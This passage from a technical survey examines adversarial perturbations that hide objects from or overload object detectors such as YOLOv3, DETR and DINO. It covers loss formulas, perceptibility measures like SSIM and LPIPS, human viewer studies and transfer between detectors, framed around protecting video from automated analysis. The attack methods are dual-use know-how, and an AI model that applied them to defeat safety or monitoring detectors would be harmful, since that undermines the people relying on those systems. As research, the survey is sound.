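- The first raises the confidence of candidates below the detector's threshold, but only up to the threshold. Extra confidence there earns nothing, so the effort spreads over as many candidates as possible.
- The second shrinks the boxes, so that suppression deletes fewer of them.
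- The third keeps the boxes of real objects in place, so that the attack goes unnoticed for longer.

If suppression never deletes an overlapping box, it compares every pair of boxes. For n boxes, that is n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 95 million for 13,800 boxes, which is enough to cut a video stream from about 40 frames per second to about 16. Shapira and colleagues call this growth factorial, but it is quadratic.

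The first part of the loss, which creates boxes, conflicts with the third, which keeps real objects detectable. With full weight on creating boxes, 19,200 candidates reached suppression and the detector found 18% of the real objects. With 70% of the weight on creating boxes, 13,800 candidates reached suppression and the detector found 56%. At the 70% setting, the false objects appeared along the sides of the picture, where driving scenes have few real ones. A protector has no reason to keep real objects detectable and could leave out the third part.

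Suppression can also delete the correct box. Winter and colleagues' ShiftAttack (2024) raises the confidence of badly placed boxes until they outrank the correct one and replace it.

### Attacking features and attention

Another approach disturbs the detector's intermediate results instead of its output. Many detectors use the same few backbones, so damage to a backbone's features may carry over to other detectors. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) trains a second network to produce the perturbation. The training combines a loss on the class scores with one that pushes the detector's feature maps towards random values, mostly where objects are likely to be. Once trained, the network produces a perturbation in a single pass, without gradient steps. In the comparison by Chow and colleagues, this method left Faster R-CNN at 18.07 mAP, much higher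 than TOG did, and its changes were far more visible, with an SSIM of 0.652.

OSFD (Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion), a 2024 method, treats features more selectively. According to Winter and colleagues, it weakens the features that matter most for an object and strengthens those around them, which produces false detections. It combines this loss with data augmentation, which uses varied versions of the image, to try to make the perturbation work on other detectors too.

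Transformer detectors need different targets because they have no dense grid of objectness scores to lower. AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), a 2025 method, multiplies the perturbation by a map that gives each place in the image a weight. It adjusts this map along with the perturbation, so the changes concentrate where the detector is most vulnerable. The "attention" in its name refers to this map, which is part of the attack, not the detector. AFOG normally makes the detector's output erratic, but it also has modes for making objects vanish and for adding false ones.

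Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) directly attack the detector's own attention, which breaks down under AFOG only as a side effect. In DETR's encoder, each position in the image gathers information from all the others, using attention weights that add up to 1. The attack first runs the clean image and marks the positions inside detected boxes. It computes corrupted weights for those positions, then uses projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that pushes the real weights towards the corrupted ones. The loss has no box or class terms.

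They tried four kinds of corruption. Suppose a position on a cyclist mostly gathers information from the rest of the cyclist. The four targets would look like this:

| | Cyclist | Bicycle | Road | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Spread evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Order reversed | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Shuffled (one example) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
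| Peak moved to the least relevant place | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

All four corruptions left DETR below 3 mAP, so the exact corruption matters little as long as the cyclist's position stops gathering information from the right places. The approach also works on DINO-Swin-L, where each position gathers information from only a few chosen points. With the same budget and number of steps, the strongest earlier attack left DINO-Swin-L at 7.3 mAP, about five times the score under this attack. These results, the most recent here, show that newer architectures are still vulnerable to an attacker who has the model, though this attack requires access to the model's internal attention values.

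### One pattern for every image

The methods above mostly compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed once and added to every image. Phantom Sponges uses one, and so does a version of TOG that makes objects vanish.

To compute TOG's universal pattern η, Chow and colleagues started from zero and went through 12,800 training images. For each image, the program adds the current pattern, works out the extra change Δη that would hide more objects, and updates the pattern:

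$$\eta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(\eta + \Delta\eta,\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\right)$$

Each step was about a fortieth of a level, small enough that no single image dominated. The program went through the whole training set up to 50 times.

| Detector (PASCAL VOC, 2020) | No attack | Made for each image | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.43 | 0.31 | 14.16 |
| SSD300 | 78.09 | 5.58 | 31.80 |
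| SSD512 | 79.83 | 9.90 | 46.17 |

The universal pattern had the same budget but did much less damage, because it can't adapt to where the objects are in each picture. SSD512 kept more than half of its original score. The pattern's advantage is that the protector only has to add stored numbers to each frame, which matters for live video. Its structure is essential here too. When Shapira and colleagues replaced their pattern with random colours within the same limit, the detector didn't slow down.

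### Changing only the objects

A perturbation made for one image doesn't have to cover all of it. One way to limit it is a mask. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, multiply the gradient by a mask M, which is zero outside the boxes that the detector currently reports:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t} L \cdot M(x_t)$$

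The program redraws the mask at every step, so once the detector no longer reports an object, that object's pixels stop changing unless another box covers them. The background keeps its original quality, which viewers may appreciate in a scene with a lot of sky or wall. But noise that appears only around people could show a reader where they are.

Cilloni and colleagues restrict which detector outputs count toward the loss, instead of which pixels can change. RetinaNet produces about 8 million numbers per image, one for each class in each of roughly 100,000 candidate boxes. In one example image, 99.98% of them were at or below 0.05. The method sums only the outputs above a chosen threshold and lowers that sum, so the gradient comes from places where the detector responds to something. The changes then gather around the objects without a mask and, unlike with a mask, can extend just outside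 an object's box.

### Trading visibility for effect

Every method must limit how much it changes the image, but methods do this in different ways. TOG sets a maximum change in advance and does as much damage as it can within that limit. Daedalus minimises the size of the change plus a constant times the attack loss, and searches for a constant that gives the desired effect. When Wang and colleagues required a stronger effect from Daedalus, the average size of the change rose slowly at first, then about fortyfold between a medium and the highest setting, because the last few boxes took by far the most change to control.

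Published budgets are hard to compare because ε doesn't always mean the same thing. Winter and colleagues point out that it limits the total change in one method and only the change per step in another. With OSFD, the largest change was 7 when ε was set to 5.

Pham and colleagues let the user choose whether their program stops when the distortion reaches a set level, when the attack reaches a set success rate, or when the detector reports no more boxes. They define distortion as 1 minus the correlation between the pixel values of the original and altered images. In their example, a sequence from a surveillance camera, the perturbation disables the detector while distortion stays under control.

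On such a sequence, a fixed distortion would damage every frame about equally, but the detector may still find someone in a crowded frame. With a fixed success rate, the detector might miss the same number of people in each frame, but difficult frames would look worse than easy ones, and viewers might see the noise come and go.

In tests on YOLOv8, a distortion of 10% gave a success rate above 80%, and larger distortions added little. But these tests counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.75, so an object whose score fell from 0.90 to 0.74 counted as hidden. Detections are harder to remove at lower thresholds. In one picture, 90 steps removed every detection at a threshold of 0.50, but a detector set to 0.25 still reported objects, though inaccurately. Another picture, in which an orange overlapped a person, took about 580 steps at 0.50. Someone protecting a picture rarely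 knows what threshold will be used, and whoever runs the detector can lower it at any time.

Larger models also required more visible changes. Hiding a bear from the smallest YOLOv8 took a distortion of 0.04%, while hiding it from the largest took 5.64%, about 140 times as much.

In this study, the method reduced the largest YOLOv8 from 40.02 to 0.05 mAP on COCO, confirming that it works on a known detector. The study's comparison with older methods is less reliable. It reports that Dense Adversary Generation barely affects two-stage detectors, reducing the score from 70.10 to 64.00, but Xie and colleagues had used the same method to bring Faster R-CNN down to 3.36.

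The distortion measure is also a weak guide to what viewers see. Correlation doesn't change when the whole picture loses contrast, so a badly faded image can score as undistorted. Because correlation is computed over the entire frame, heavy noise on a small, distant person hardly affects the score, even if the viewer is looking at that person.

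## How is it measured whether viewers notice or accept the change?

The standard measures of image change miss some kinds of change, and researchers use them mainly because a program can compute them instantly. Tests with people are slow and easy to get wrong, but a measure is useful only if it predicts what people would see.

### Measures of pixel change

The simplest measures are norms, which reduce all the changes in an image to one number:

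- **L0** is the number of pixels that changed.
- **L2** is the square root of the sum of all squared changes.
- **L∞** is the largest single change, which is what the budget ε usually limits.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes, and converts it to decibels. For values from 0 to 255:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

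A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every value moves by 8, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(65,025 / 64), or about 30 dB. If every value moves by 16, the MSE is 256 and the PSNR is about 24 dB. Doubling the change lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB.

These measures can give the same score to very different pictures. Here are three ways to change a 300-by-300 image:

| Change | Share of pixels changed | L∞ | L2 | PSNR |
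|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 8 | 100% | 8 | 4,157 | 30.1 dB |
| Every value moves by 8, up or down at random | 100% | 8 | 4,157 | 30.1 dB |
| 1% of pixels move by 80 | 1% | 80 | 4,157 | 30.1 dB |

The first picture is slightly brighter, which few people would notice without the original. The second is grainy. In the third, the changed pixels could form a 30-by-30 blotch over someone's face. L2 and PSNR are the same for all three pictures. L0 and L∞ are different for the third but the same for the first two. No measure in the table depends on where in the picture the change falls.

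### Measures modelled on perception

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images in small windows and averages the results. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered copy, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

Here μ is the average value in the window, and σ² is the variance, which is high where the picture is busy. The covariance σ_xy is high when both windows get lighter and darker in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually about 6.5 and 58.5.

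With the random change of 8 levels from the table, SSIM falls to about 0.51 in a patch of clear sky, where values have a standard deviation of 2, but stays at about 0.98 in foliage with a standard deviation of 40. This matches human vision, since busy texture hides noise. Brightening a mid-grey window by 8 levels gives an SSIM of about 0.998, so SSIM also separates the first two rows of the table. But like correlation, it covers the whole frame, so it can miss heavy damage to a small face. Many programs also compute it from brightness alone, which leaves out colour changes.

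LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a neural network trained to classify photographs and measures the distance between the network's internal features. Identical images score 0. Winter and colleagues prefer it to the other measures because the researchers who introduced it in 2018 found that it agreed much better with people's judgements.

LPIPS, however, may overstate how visible an adversarial perturbation is, because a classifier's features can respond strongly to patterns that people overlook. It could also understate the visibility of a perturbation if the attack optimises for a low LPIPS. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical of automated measures in general and cite evidence that these measures predict human perception poorly.

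### Attacks compared on the same photographs

Winter and colleagues applied these measures to attacks on one set of test photographs. Two of the attacks, EBAD and CAA, make detectors mislabel objects. EBAD's budget limits the total change, while CAA's limits only the change per step. The table gives averages, with the standard deviation between images after the ±.

| Attack and budget setting | L∞ | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
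|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
| CAA, 10 | 44 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 ± 0.08 |
| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 ± 0.08 |
| Phantom Sponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| CAA, 30 | 56 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| EBAD, 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| EBAD, 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 ± 0.16 |

Winter and colleagues' main example is OSFD, the attack on detector features. It has the smallest maximum change (L∞), at 7, but its LPIPS, given as 0.19 in their discussion, is nearly double that of EBAD at a budget of 10. They conclude that L∞ completely fails to measure what people see.

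The OSFD example is weaker evidence against L∞ than it appears, because some of the measured difference must come from resizing. OSFD resizes each image before perturbing it, and the maximum of 7 applies to the resized image, but the researchers computed L2, SSIM and LPIPS after returning it to its original size. Photographs in this test set are at most 500 pixels on a side, so they have at most 750,000 values. If no value changed by more than 7, L2 could not exceed about 6,060, but the average is 8,256. Phantom Sponges and EBAD are clearer evidence against L∞. Phantom Sponges changes some values by 90 and has an LPIPS of 0.23, while EBAD at the 30 setting changes no value by more than 30 but has a higher LPIPS of 0.40.

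L2 follows LPIPS much more closely. The two measures rank the attacks in the same order, except that CAA at 30 and Phantom Sponges swap places. Winter and colleagues suggest that L2 might be a better limit for attacks meant to stay invisible.

The same attack can be far more visible in one image than in another. If LPIPS scores follow a bell curve, about one image in ten would exceed 0.2 even under EBAD at 10, the mildest attack in the table. A protector would have to check the worst images, because some can look bad even when the average score is acceptable.

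As a rough guide, Winter and colleagues say perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2 are hardly perceptible and those above 0.3 leave visible artefacts. They call this purely empirical and say finding a real threshold would take an in-depth study. They also advise readers to view their sample images at 300% zoom, though people don't normally watch videos at that magnification.

### What papers call imperceptible

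Many papers pick a perturbation budget and call the result imperceptible. In *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) perturb videos to rank higher in search results, and they call changes within a budget of 16/255 imperceptible. Their PSNR of 33.6 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 5 levels, so most values stay well within the limit of 16. However, the budget allows changes that would lower PSNR to 24 dB.

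*VideoGuard* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) protects videos from AI editing tools. It places the human perceptual range for SSIM between 0.75 and 0.85, without giving a source, and describes perturbation budgets of 8/255 to 16/255 as bearable. No single SSIM range can mark the limit of human perception if the same noise scores 0.51 in sky and 0.98 in foliage. The paper's human study doesn't show whether viewers notice or accept the change either, because participants rated the editing tools' output rather than the protected videos that ordinary viewers would watch.

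*Anti-Prompt* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also lacks a viewer test of the altered images. It protects photographs from being turned into fake videos and calls a budget of 8/255 imperceptible, but its participants judged only the generated videos. The protected photographs have an LPIPS of 0.196 or 0.228, depending on the target model, which is around the level where Winter and colleagues' rough guide becomes doubtful. Their PSNR of 34 to 35 dB is slightly better than in the video-search study, yet LPIPS in that study was only 0.045. LPIPS scores vary with the network and the image size, so a threshold from one paper may not hold in another.

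In *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024) consider whether people accept a perturbation, as well as whether they notice it. They say that perturbation budgets of 11/255 and 17/255, common in earlier work on protecting photographs, are generally unacceptable to the people pictured. That seems plausible, since people look closely at faces, especially their own. But they are probably harder to please than someone watching a stream to follow what is happening.

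One research team's own measure of visibility discards the fine detail in both images and compares what remains, because people are more sensitive to coarse changes. The perturbation then ends up in the fine detail, which the measure leaves out. Viewers may still notice it, depending on how close they sit.

### How a test with viewers works

In a forced choice, participants see the original and the altered image side by side and must say which one is altered. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time, so 50% accuracy means that the change is invisible under those conditions. People often do better than chance while believing that they are guessing, and this partial ability would not show up in the results if they could answer "no difference". *AUV-Fusion* (2025), a study of attacks on shopping recommendations, used this method with 100 volunteers and 50 image pairs.

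Forced choices can also locate the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that people detect at an agreed rate. The rate is often 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. A common method is the staircase, in which the program lowers the budget after two correct answers in a row and raises it after every wrong one. The budget settles where viewers have a 50% chance of giving two correct answers in a row, so the chance p of a single correct answer is about 71% (p² = 0.5). The staircase gives a threshold for each kind of picture, which is more useful to a protector than a pass or fail at one arbitrary budget.

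Side-by-side viewing is the strictest test, and it is appropriate when someone may compare a forgery with the original. Viewers of a live stream have no original, so the relevant test is to show participants one picture at a time and ask whether it looks altered. Some of the pictures must be unaltered. Participants who flag 80% of altered pictures and 10% of unaltered ones can see the change, whereas those who flag 80% and 70% are mostly calling pictures altered whether or not they are. Psychologists combine the two rates into a sensitivity score called d′, which is about 2.1 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. A score of 0 means that people can't tell altered pictures from unaltered ones.

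Whether viewers notice a perturbation can depend on their distance from the screen. On a 24-inch full-HD monitor 60 cm away, one degree of the visual field covers about 38 pixels. Noise that alternates between light and dark from pixel to pixel then has 19 cycles per degree, or 38 from 120 cm. People see contrast best at a few cycles per degree and see almost none beyond about 50, so the noise fades as they move back. At 300% zoom and 60 cm, the noise has only about 6 cycles per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive. In online studies, participants use their own screens at whatever distance they like, so the results are averages over unknown viewing conditions.

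A pattern that nobody notices in half a second may become obvious over an hour. Tests with still images also can't reveal flicker between video frames.

None of the measures above tests whether viewers accept the change. Television engineers have long used a five-point scale that distinguishes noticing a change from being annoyed by it: imperceptible, perceptible but not annoying, slightly annoying, annoying, and very annoying. Someone altering images to protect them from machine vision could often settle for the second grade.

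### What recent studies found

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested whether 330 people recruited online could detect perturbations at different pixel budgets. After seeing examples of clean and altered images, each participant viewed ten small photographs of birds in five versions, one unaltered and four perturbed at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. Participants did poorly at the smallest budgets but spotted most of the altered pictures at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255, the budget that many papers call imperceptible. Detection was probably easier than in everyday viewing, because participants knew what to look for and saw the same bird more than once.

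The same paper also measured the accuracy of classifiers under white-box attacks at these budgets. At 1/255, which people rarely noticed, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 73.72% to 0.15%. A ResNet-50 trained on perturbed images, with guidance from people on which parts of the picture mattered, still had 42.65% accuracy. Attacks had to use a budget of 8/255, which most participants could see, to reduce that model's accuracy to 5.04%.

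People noticed much less in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026). The researchers attacked models that answer questions about images, then asked ten groups of participants to sort 25 altered and 25 clean pictures. Participants flagged 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. At 8/255 they also mistook more clean pictures for altered ones, which suggests they were closer to guessing.

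At the same budget of 8/255, people spotted more than 80% of altered pictures in one study and 27.4% in the other. The two studies used different attacks and pictures.

A second test in the same paper compared four attacks at 16/255. Each of ten participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed, though all 40 were. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half the pictures, the four rates must average about 50%, however visible the perturbations are. The rates can therefore be used to rank the attacks, but they don't measure how often viewers would detect a perturbation.

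*IAP* (2025) tested patches designed to blend into the picture. Its 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and most knew about adversarial examples. They compared altered and clean images side by side, and could answer that one was altered, that both looked clean or that both looked altered. They correctly identified the new patches 4.2% of the time, against 94.5% for an older method. The difference is too large for the study design alone to explain. But 4.2% can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing in a forced choice, because participants could answer that both images looked clean, and some may have had a weak impression that they didn't report.

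*SCOOTER* is the most careful of these studies. Fazlija and colleagues collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people on real and altered photographs. They tested six attacks with no pixel budget, three that change colours and three that use image generators to alter the picture. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they understood the task. Further checks during the study caught people who weren't paying attention. The recruitment text avoided hints about what the researchers hoped to find.

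Fazlija and colleagues also use a different statistical test from the usual one. Failing to find a difference between real and altered images proves little, since the study may have been too small to detect one. They instead require evidence that the average ratings for real and altered images lie within 0.2 points of each other, and none of the six attacks met this requirement. Altered images that scored 0.1 points higher with a margin of error of 0.05 would pass, but with a margin of 0.3 the result would be inconclusive.

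Fazlija and colleagues compare altered pictures with others from the same source, not with an ideal photograph. ImageNet pictures often have poor lighting and low resolution, so an altered picture with the same faults can still count as natural. The same standard would suit a video call or a security camera, where viewers expect some blur and blockiness.

They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can analyse images, to look for signs of alteration. It consistently flagged altered pictures from four of the six attacks, so it is useful as a cheap first check. However, someone could use the same kind of model to identify protected videos.

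Tian and colleagues ran a much smaller viewer test, in which 17 experts in adversarial attacks looked at 43 groups of videos and chose the stealthiest of three attacks in each. They chose the new attack, ViPro, in 42.69% of cases, Co-Attack in 39.47% and SGA in 17.84%. If every expert judged every group, there were 731 choices, and chance alone could easily produce the gap of about three percentage points between ViPro and Co-Attack. More importantly, the experts never had to say whether they noticed a change, so an attack could win even if its perturbation was obvious, as long as the other two were more visible.

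SGA's scores are almost the same as ViPro's, with an SSIM of 0.940 against 0.944, a PSNR of 33.33 against 33.60 dB and an LPIPS of 0.048 against 0.045. Yet the experts preferred ViPro more than twice as often, and Tian and colleagues describe SGA's patterns as the most obvious. SGA ranked last on all three measures, but the small differences in score did not reflect how much worse it looked.

### Can viewers still do their task?

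How good a video looks doesn't determine whether it is usable, because even a pleasant picture can lack a detail that viewers need. Researchers therefore have to test people on the task the video is meant for, such as noticing a fall on a hospital ward or knowing who scored in a match. They compare accuracy and speed on the original and protected videos, using different viewers for each version so that nobody remembers the answers.

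*SCOOTER* includes a simple version of this requirement in its definition of an adversarial example: the label that most people give the original must also be the most common label for the altered copy. This is too lenient for a protector. Suppose 95 out of 100 people recognise an ambulance in the original, but only 40 recognise it in the altered copy and the other 60 give scattered answers. The altered copy still passes because "ambulance" is the most common label, even though most viewers got it wrong.

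The size of a change also poorly predicts whether a picture stays recognisable. In Borji's experiments, which mostly used a second model in place of people, random noise made pictures harder to recognise than deliberate changes of the same strength did.

A proper task test needs many human viewings. Suppose staff notice 95% of falls on ordinary video, and a hospital wants to be reasonably sure that protection lowers this by less than five percentage points. The test would need about 235 independent viewings of each version to meet the usual statistical standards of a 5% risk of wrongly approving the protected video and an 80% chance of approving it if it is as good as the ordinary video.

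## Does a perturbation made for one detector work on another?

A hospital can test a protected video on its own staff, but usually not on the detector it wants to fool. The people who analyse such videos rarely announce which model they use. They can replace it, retrain it on their own footage, or analyse a recording years later with a detector that did not exist when the video was made. They can also run several detectors on the same frame, in which case the hospital has to fool all of them. The hospital therefore has to compute the perturbation on surrogate detectors and rely on it transferring to the ones actually used. Transfer has improved a great deal since 2020 but still varies widely between detectors.

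### The same detector in different software

A perturbation can lose most of its effect on a different implementation of the same model. Winter and colleagues tested TOG on the YOLOv3 from TOG's own code and on the YOLOv3 from MMDetection, a widely used library of detectors. The two share a design but probably have different weights. The untargeted attack cut TOG's YOLOv3 from 78.72 to 1.88 mAP, but MMDetection's only from 75.84 to 59.47. The version that makes objects vanish, which a protector would want, left TOG's at 17.22 and MMDetection's at 66.87.

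A perturbation also weakens when the detector runs at a different image size. Chow and colleagues computed a TOG perturbation for inputs of 416 by 416 pixels, where it reduced YOLOv3 to 0.56 mAP. At four other sizes between 352 and 480 pixels, the detector scored between 11 and 25 mAP, still far below its clean score of about 83.

Resizing weakened AFOG much more, the attack that *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) tested on twelve transformer detectors. In a white-box test by Winter and colleagues, AFOG lowered DETR's score to 13.23 mAP, but the score rose to 66.56 after they resized the altered images to their original dimensions. A protector can't control how a reader resizes a video, so a perturbation this fragile could fail even against a known model.

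### Several surrogates at once

A perturbation that fools several different models is more likely to exploit something that other models share. The usual method is to add up the surrogates' losses, each with a weight α, and lower the total:

$$L = \alpha_1 L_1 + \alpha_2 L_2 + \dots + \alpha_N L_N$$

*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduced CAA, an attack that combines this with the fact that detectors take an object's surroundings into account. CAA uses statistics on which objects appear together in photographs, how far apart, and at what relative sizes. To make a detector label a bird as a table, it may also make the detector label a second bird as a chair and detect another chair where there is none. It adds these helper objects one at a time and submits the image to the target detector after each, up to six times, just to check whether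 the attack has worked and it can stop. Its success rate was on average more than 10 percentage points higher than that of attacks that ignore context.

Some of the same researchers then found that the weights α matter a great deal. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) report that YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. With equal weights, the attack therefore concentrates on YOLOv3 and neglects the other surrogate. Their method, EBAD, sets each weight to

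$$\alpha_i = \frac{L_1 + \dots + L_N}{N\,L_i}$$

If the two losses are 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and each surrogate contributes 30.5 to the total. EBAD can then adjust the weights by querying the target. It raises or lowers one weight, recomputes the perturbation, submits the image, and keeps the weight that gives the lowest loss on the target.

The table gives the percentage of images in which a chosen object received a chosen wrong label, at a budget of 10/255. RetinaNet and DETR were not among the surrogates.

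| Weights | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | RetinaNet | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.9 | 91.5 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| Balanced | 71.1 | 85.7 | 30.9 | 12.2 |
| Balanced, then tuned with up to five queries | 86.0 | 96.9 | 53.2 | 29.0 |

Attacks also transferred better with more surrogates. Success on DETR rose from 10.6% with one surrogate to 53.2% with five, though the fifth barely improved success on RetinaNet.

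Most protectors can't achieve the best of these results. Tuning the weights requires the target's loss, which detectors don't normally expose, so Winter and colleagues call this setting grey-box. Someone who doesn't know which detector will process the image can't query it at all, and without queries, balancing achieved only 12.2% on DETR. Both attacks also aim to make the detector assign wrong labels, which doesn't hide anyone.

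The protector has to guess the type of model as well as the specific model. Cai and colleagues found that perturbations made on detectors rarely fooled semantic segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, and that those made on segmentation models almost never fooled detectors. When the surrogates included both types, one perturbation with a budget of 10/255 succeeded 60–70% of the time on an unseen model of each type. A protector worried about video language models would need to consider those separately too.

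### Disturbing the backbone

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, ignore the boxes and attack the backbone, which many detectors share. Their method, OSFD, raises the loss

$$L = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j} \left(F_{ij}(T(\tilde{x})) - k\,F_{ij}(x)\right)^2$$

where x is the original image and x̃ the altered one. F_ij is the j-th of the N_i feature values at stage i of the backbone, and k is a constant, set to 3 in the benchmark below. T is a random combination of slight rotation, resizing and blur, so the perturbation can't depend on the exact position of every pixel.

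The attack increases the squared difference between the altered image's features and three times the clean image's features. Suppose a feature has the value 5 on a pedestrian, so the tripled clean value is 15. The altered image's feature starts near 5, which gives a squared difference of about 100. Lowering it to 4 raises the squared difference to 121, so the attack weakens the features on the pedestrian. Just outside the pedestrian, the clean value is close to 0 and stays there when tripled. If a rotation moves a weak response of 1 into that spot, raising the response to 2 increases the squared difference from about 1 to about 4. The attack therefore strengthens the features around the pedestrian, and other detectors confuse the person with the background.

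Ding and colleagues made perturbations using a Faster R-CNN and tested them on seven other detectors, whose average clean score was about 62 mAP. The OSFD attack reduced that average to 3.9, and the TOG attack reduced it to 13.0. TOG worked much better here than on the second YOLOv3 in Winter and colleagues' test, probably in part because Ding and colleagues added two standard techniques for improving transfer.

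### Seven detectors compared

Winter and colleagues compared these attacks on seven detectors trained on COCO, using photographs from another benchmark, VOC2007. The table gives the relative fall in mAP, in percent. An asterisk marks white-box results, where the attack used the tested detector to make the perturbation. CAA and EBAD are at a setting of 30, and the last three columns show results for OSFD perturbations made on three different detectors.

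| Detector and backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
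| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* |
| YOLOX, CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

OSFD transfers well to every detector except DINO. DETR keeps at most about 8 mAP under OSFD, but DINO keeps about 54 even under the most damaging version. CAA and EBAD barely affect DINO, even though both leave visible artefacts at this setting. DINO is still vulnerable to perturbations, since the white-box attack by Jayasundara and colleagues almost completely disabled a version with the same type of backbone.

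The benchmark doesn't directly show whether a perturbation that hides objects from one detector also hides them from another, because it includes no recent attack of that kind. Winter and colleagues found none with public code. OSFD may lower mAP by adding false boxes rather than hiding real objects. It also takes 44 seconds per image on their hardware, so a minute of video at 25 frames per second would take about 18 hours.

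### Is it the transformer or the backbone?

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors, but their results suggest that transfer depends more on the backbone than on whether the detector is a transformer.

DETR is a transformer detector with a convolutional backbone, ResNet-50. It loses about 90% of its score under OSFD, much like Faster R-CNN. In this benchmark, Mask R-CNN is a conventional two-stage detector with a transformer backbone, Swin. It loses 16–17% under CAA and EBAD, while DETR loses 54–55%. YOLOX has a convolutional backbone but loses even less than Mask R-CNN under these attacks.

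The surrogates for CAA and EBAD had Darknet-53 and ResNet-50 backbones. FCOS and DETR also use ResNet-50, and they lose 39–55%, compared with 4–17% for the three detectors with other backbones. DINO, which has a Swin backbone, likewise loses most when OSFD's surrogate is Mask R-CNN, the other Swin model, but it still keeps 60% of its score. DINO's backbone is much larger than Mask R-CNN's, and it is the most accurate detector in the test, so size or training may also protect it. Testing DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone would help to separate these causes.

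Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) come close to such a test in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. They used projected gradient descent at 16/255 on driving scenes, with detectors that combine different designs and backbones. These are the results for perturbations made on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50:

| Target | Shared with the surrogate | Clean mAP | mAP after the attack |
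|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Backbone | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Design and type of backbone | 30.3 | 7.5 |
| RetinaNet, PVT (a transformer) | Neither | 29.8 | 12.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | Design | 31.8 | 17.0 |

The target detector loses 92% of its score when it has the same backbone as the detector the perturbation was made for but a different design. The loss is 47% when the target has the same design but a Swin backbone, which is less than the loss for the detector that shares neither. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the backbone matters more than the design.

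Perturbations made on Mask2Former, a segmentation model with a Swin-T backbone, transferred poorly to all six detectors, but they had the largest effect on the Faster R-CNN with the same backbone. Its score fell 30%, from 31.8 to 22.4, while the other detectors' scores fell 17–20%.

Even between models that share a backbone, perturbations need a substantial budget to transfer. Perturbations made on the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN lowered the mAP of a segmentation model with the same backbone from 19.8 to 13.4 at a budget of 4/255, to 6.2 at 8/255 and to 1.5 at 16/255. Many viewers may notice the perturbation at the larger budgets, which work best.

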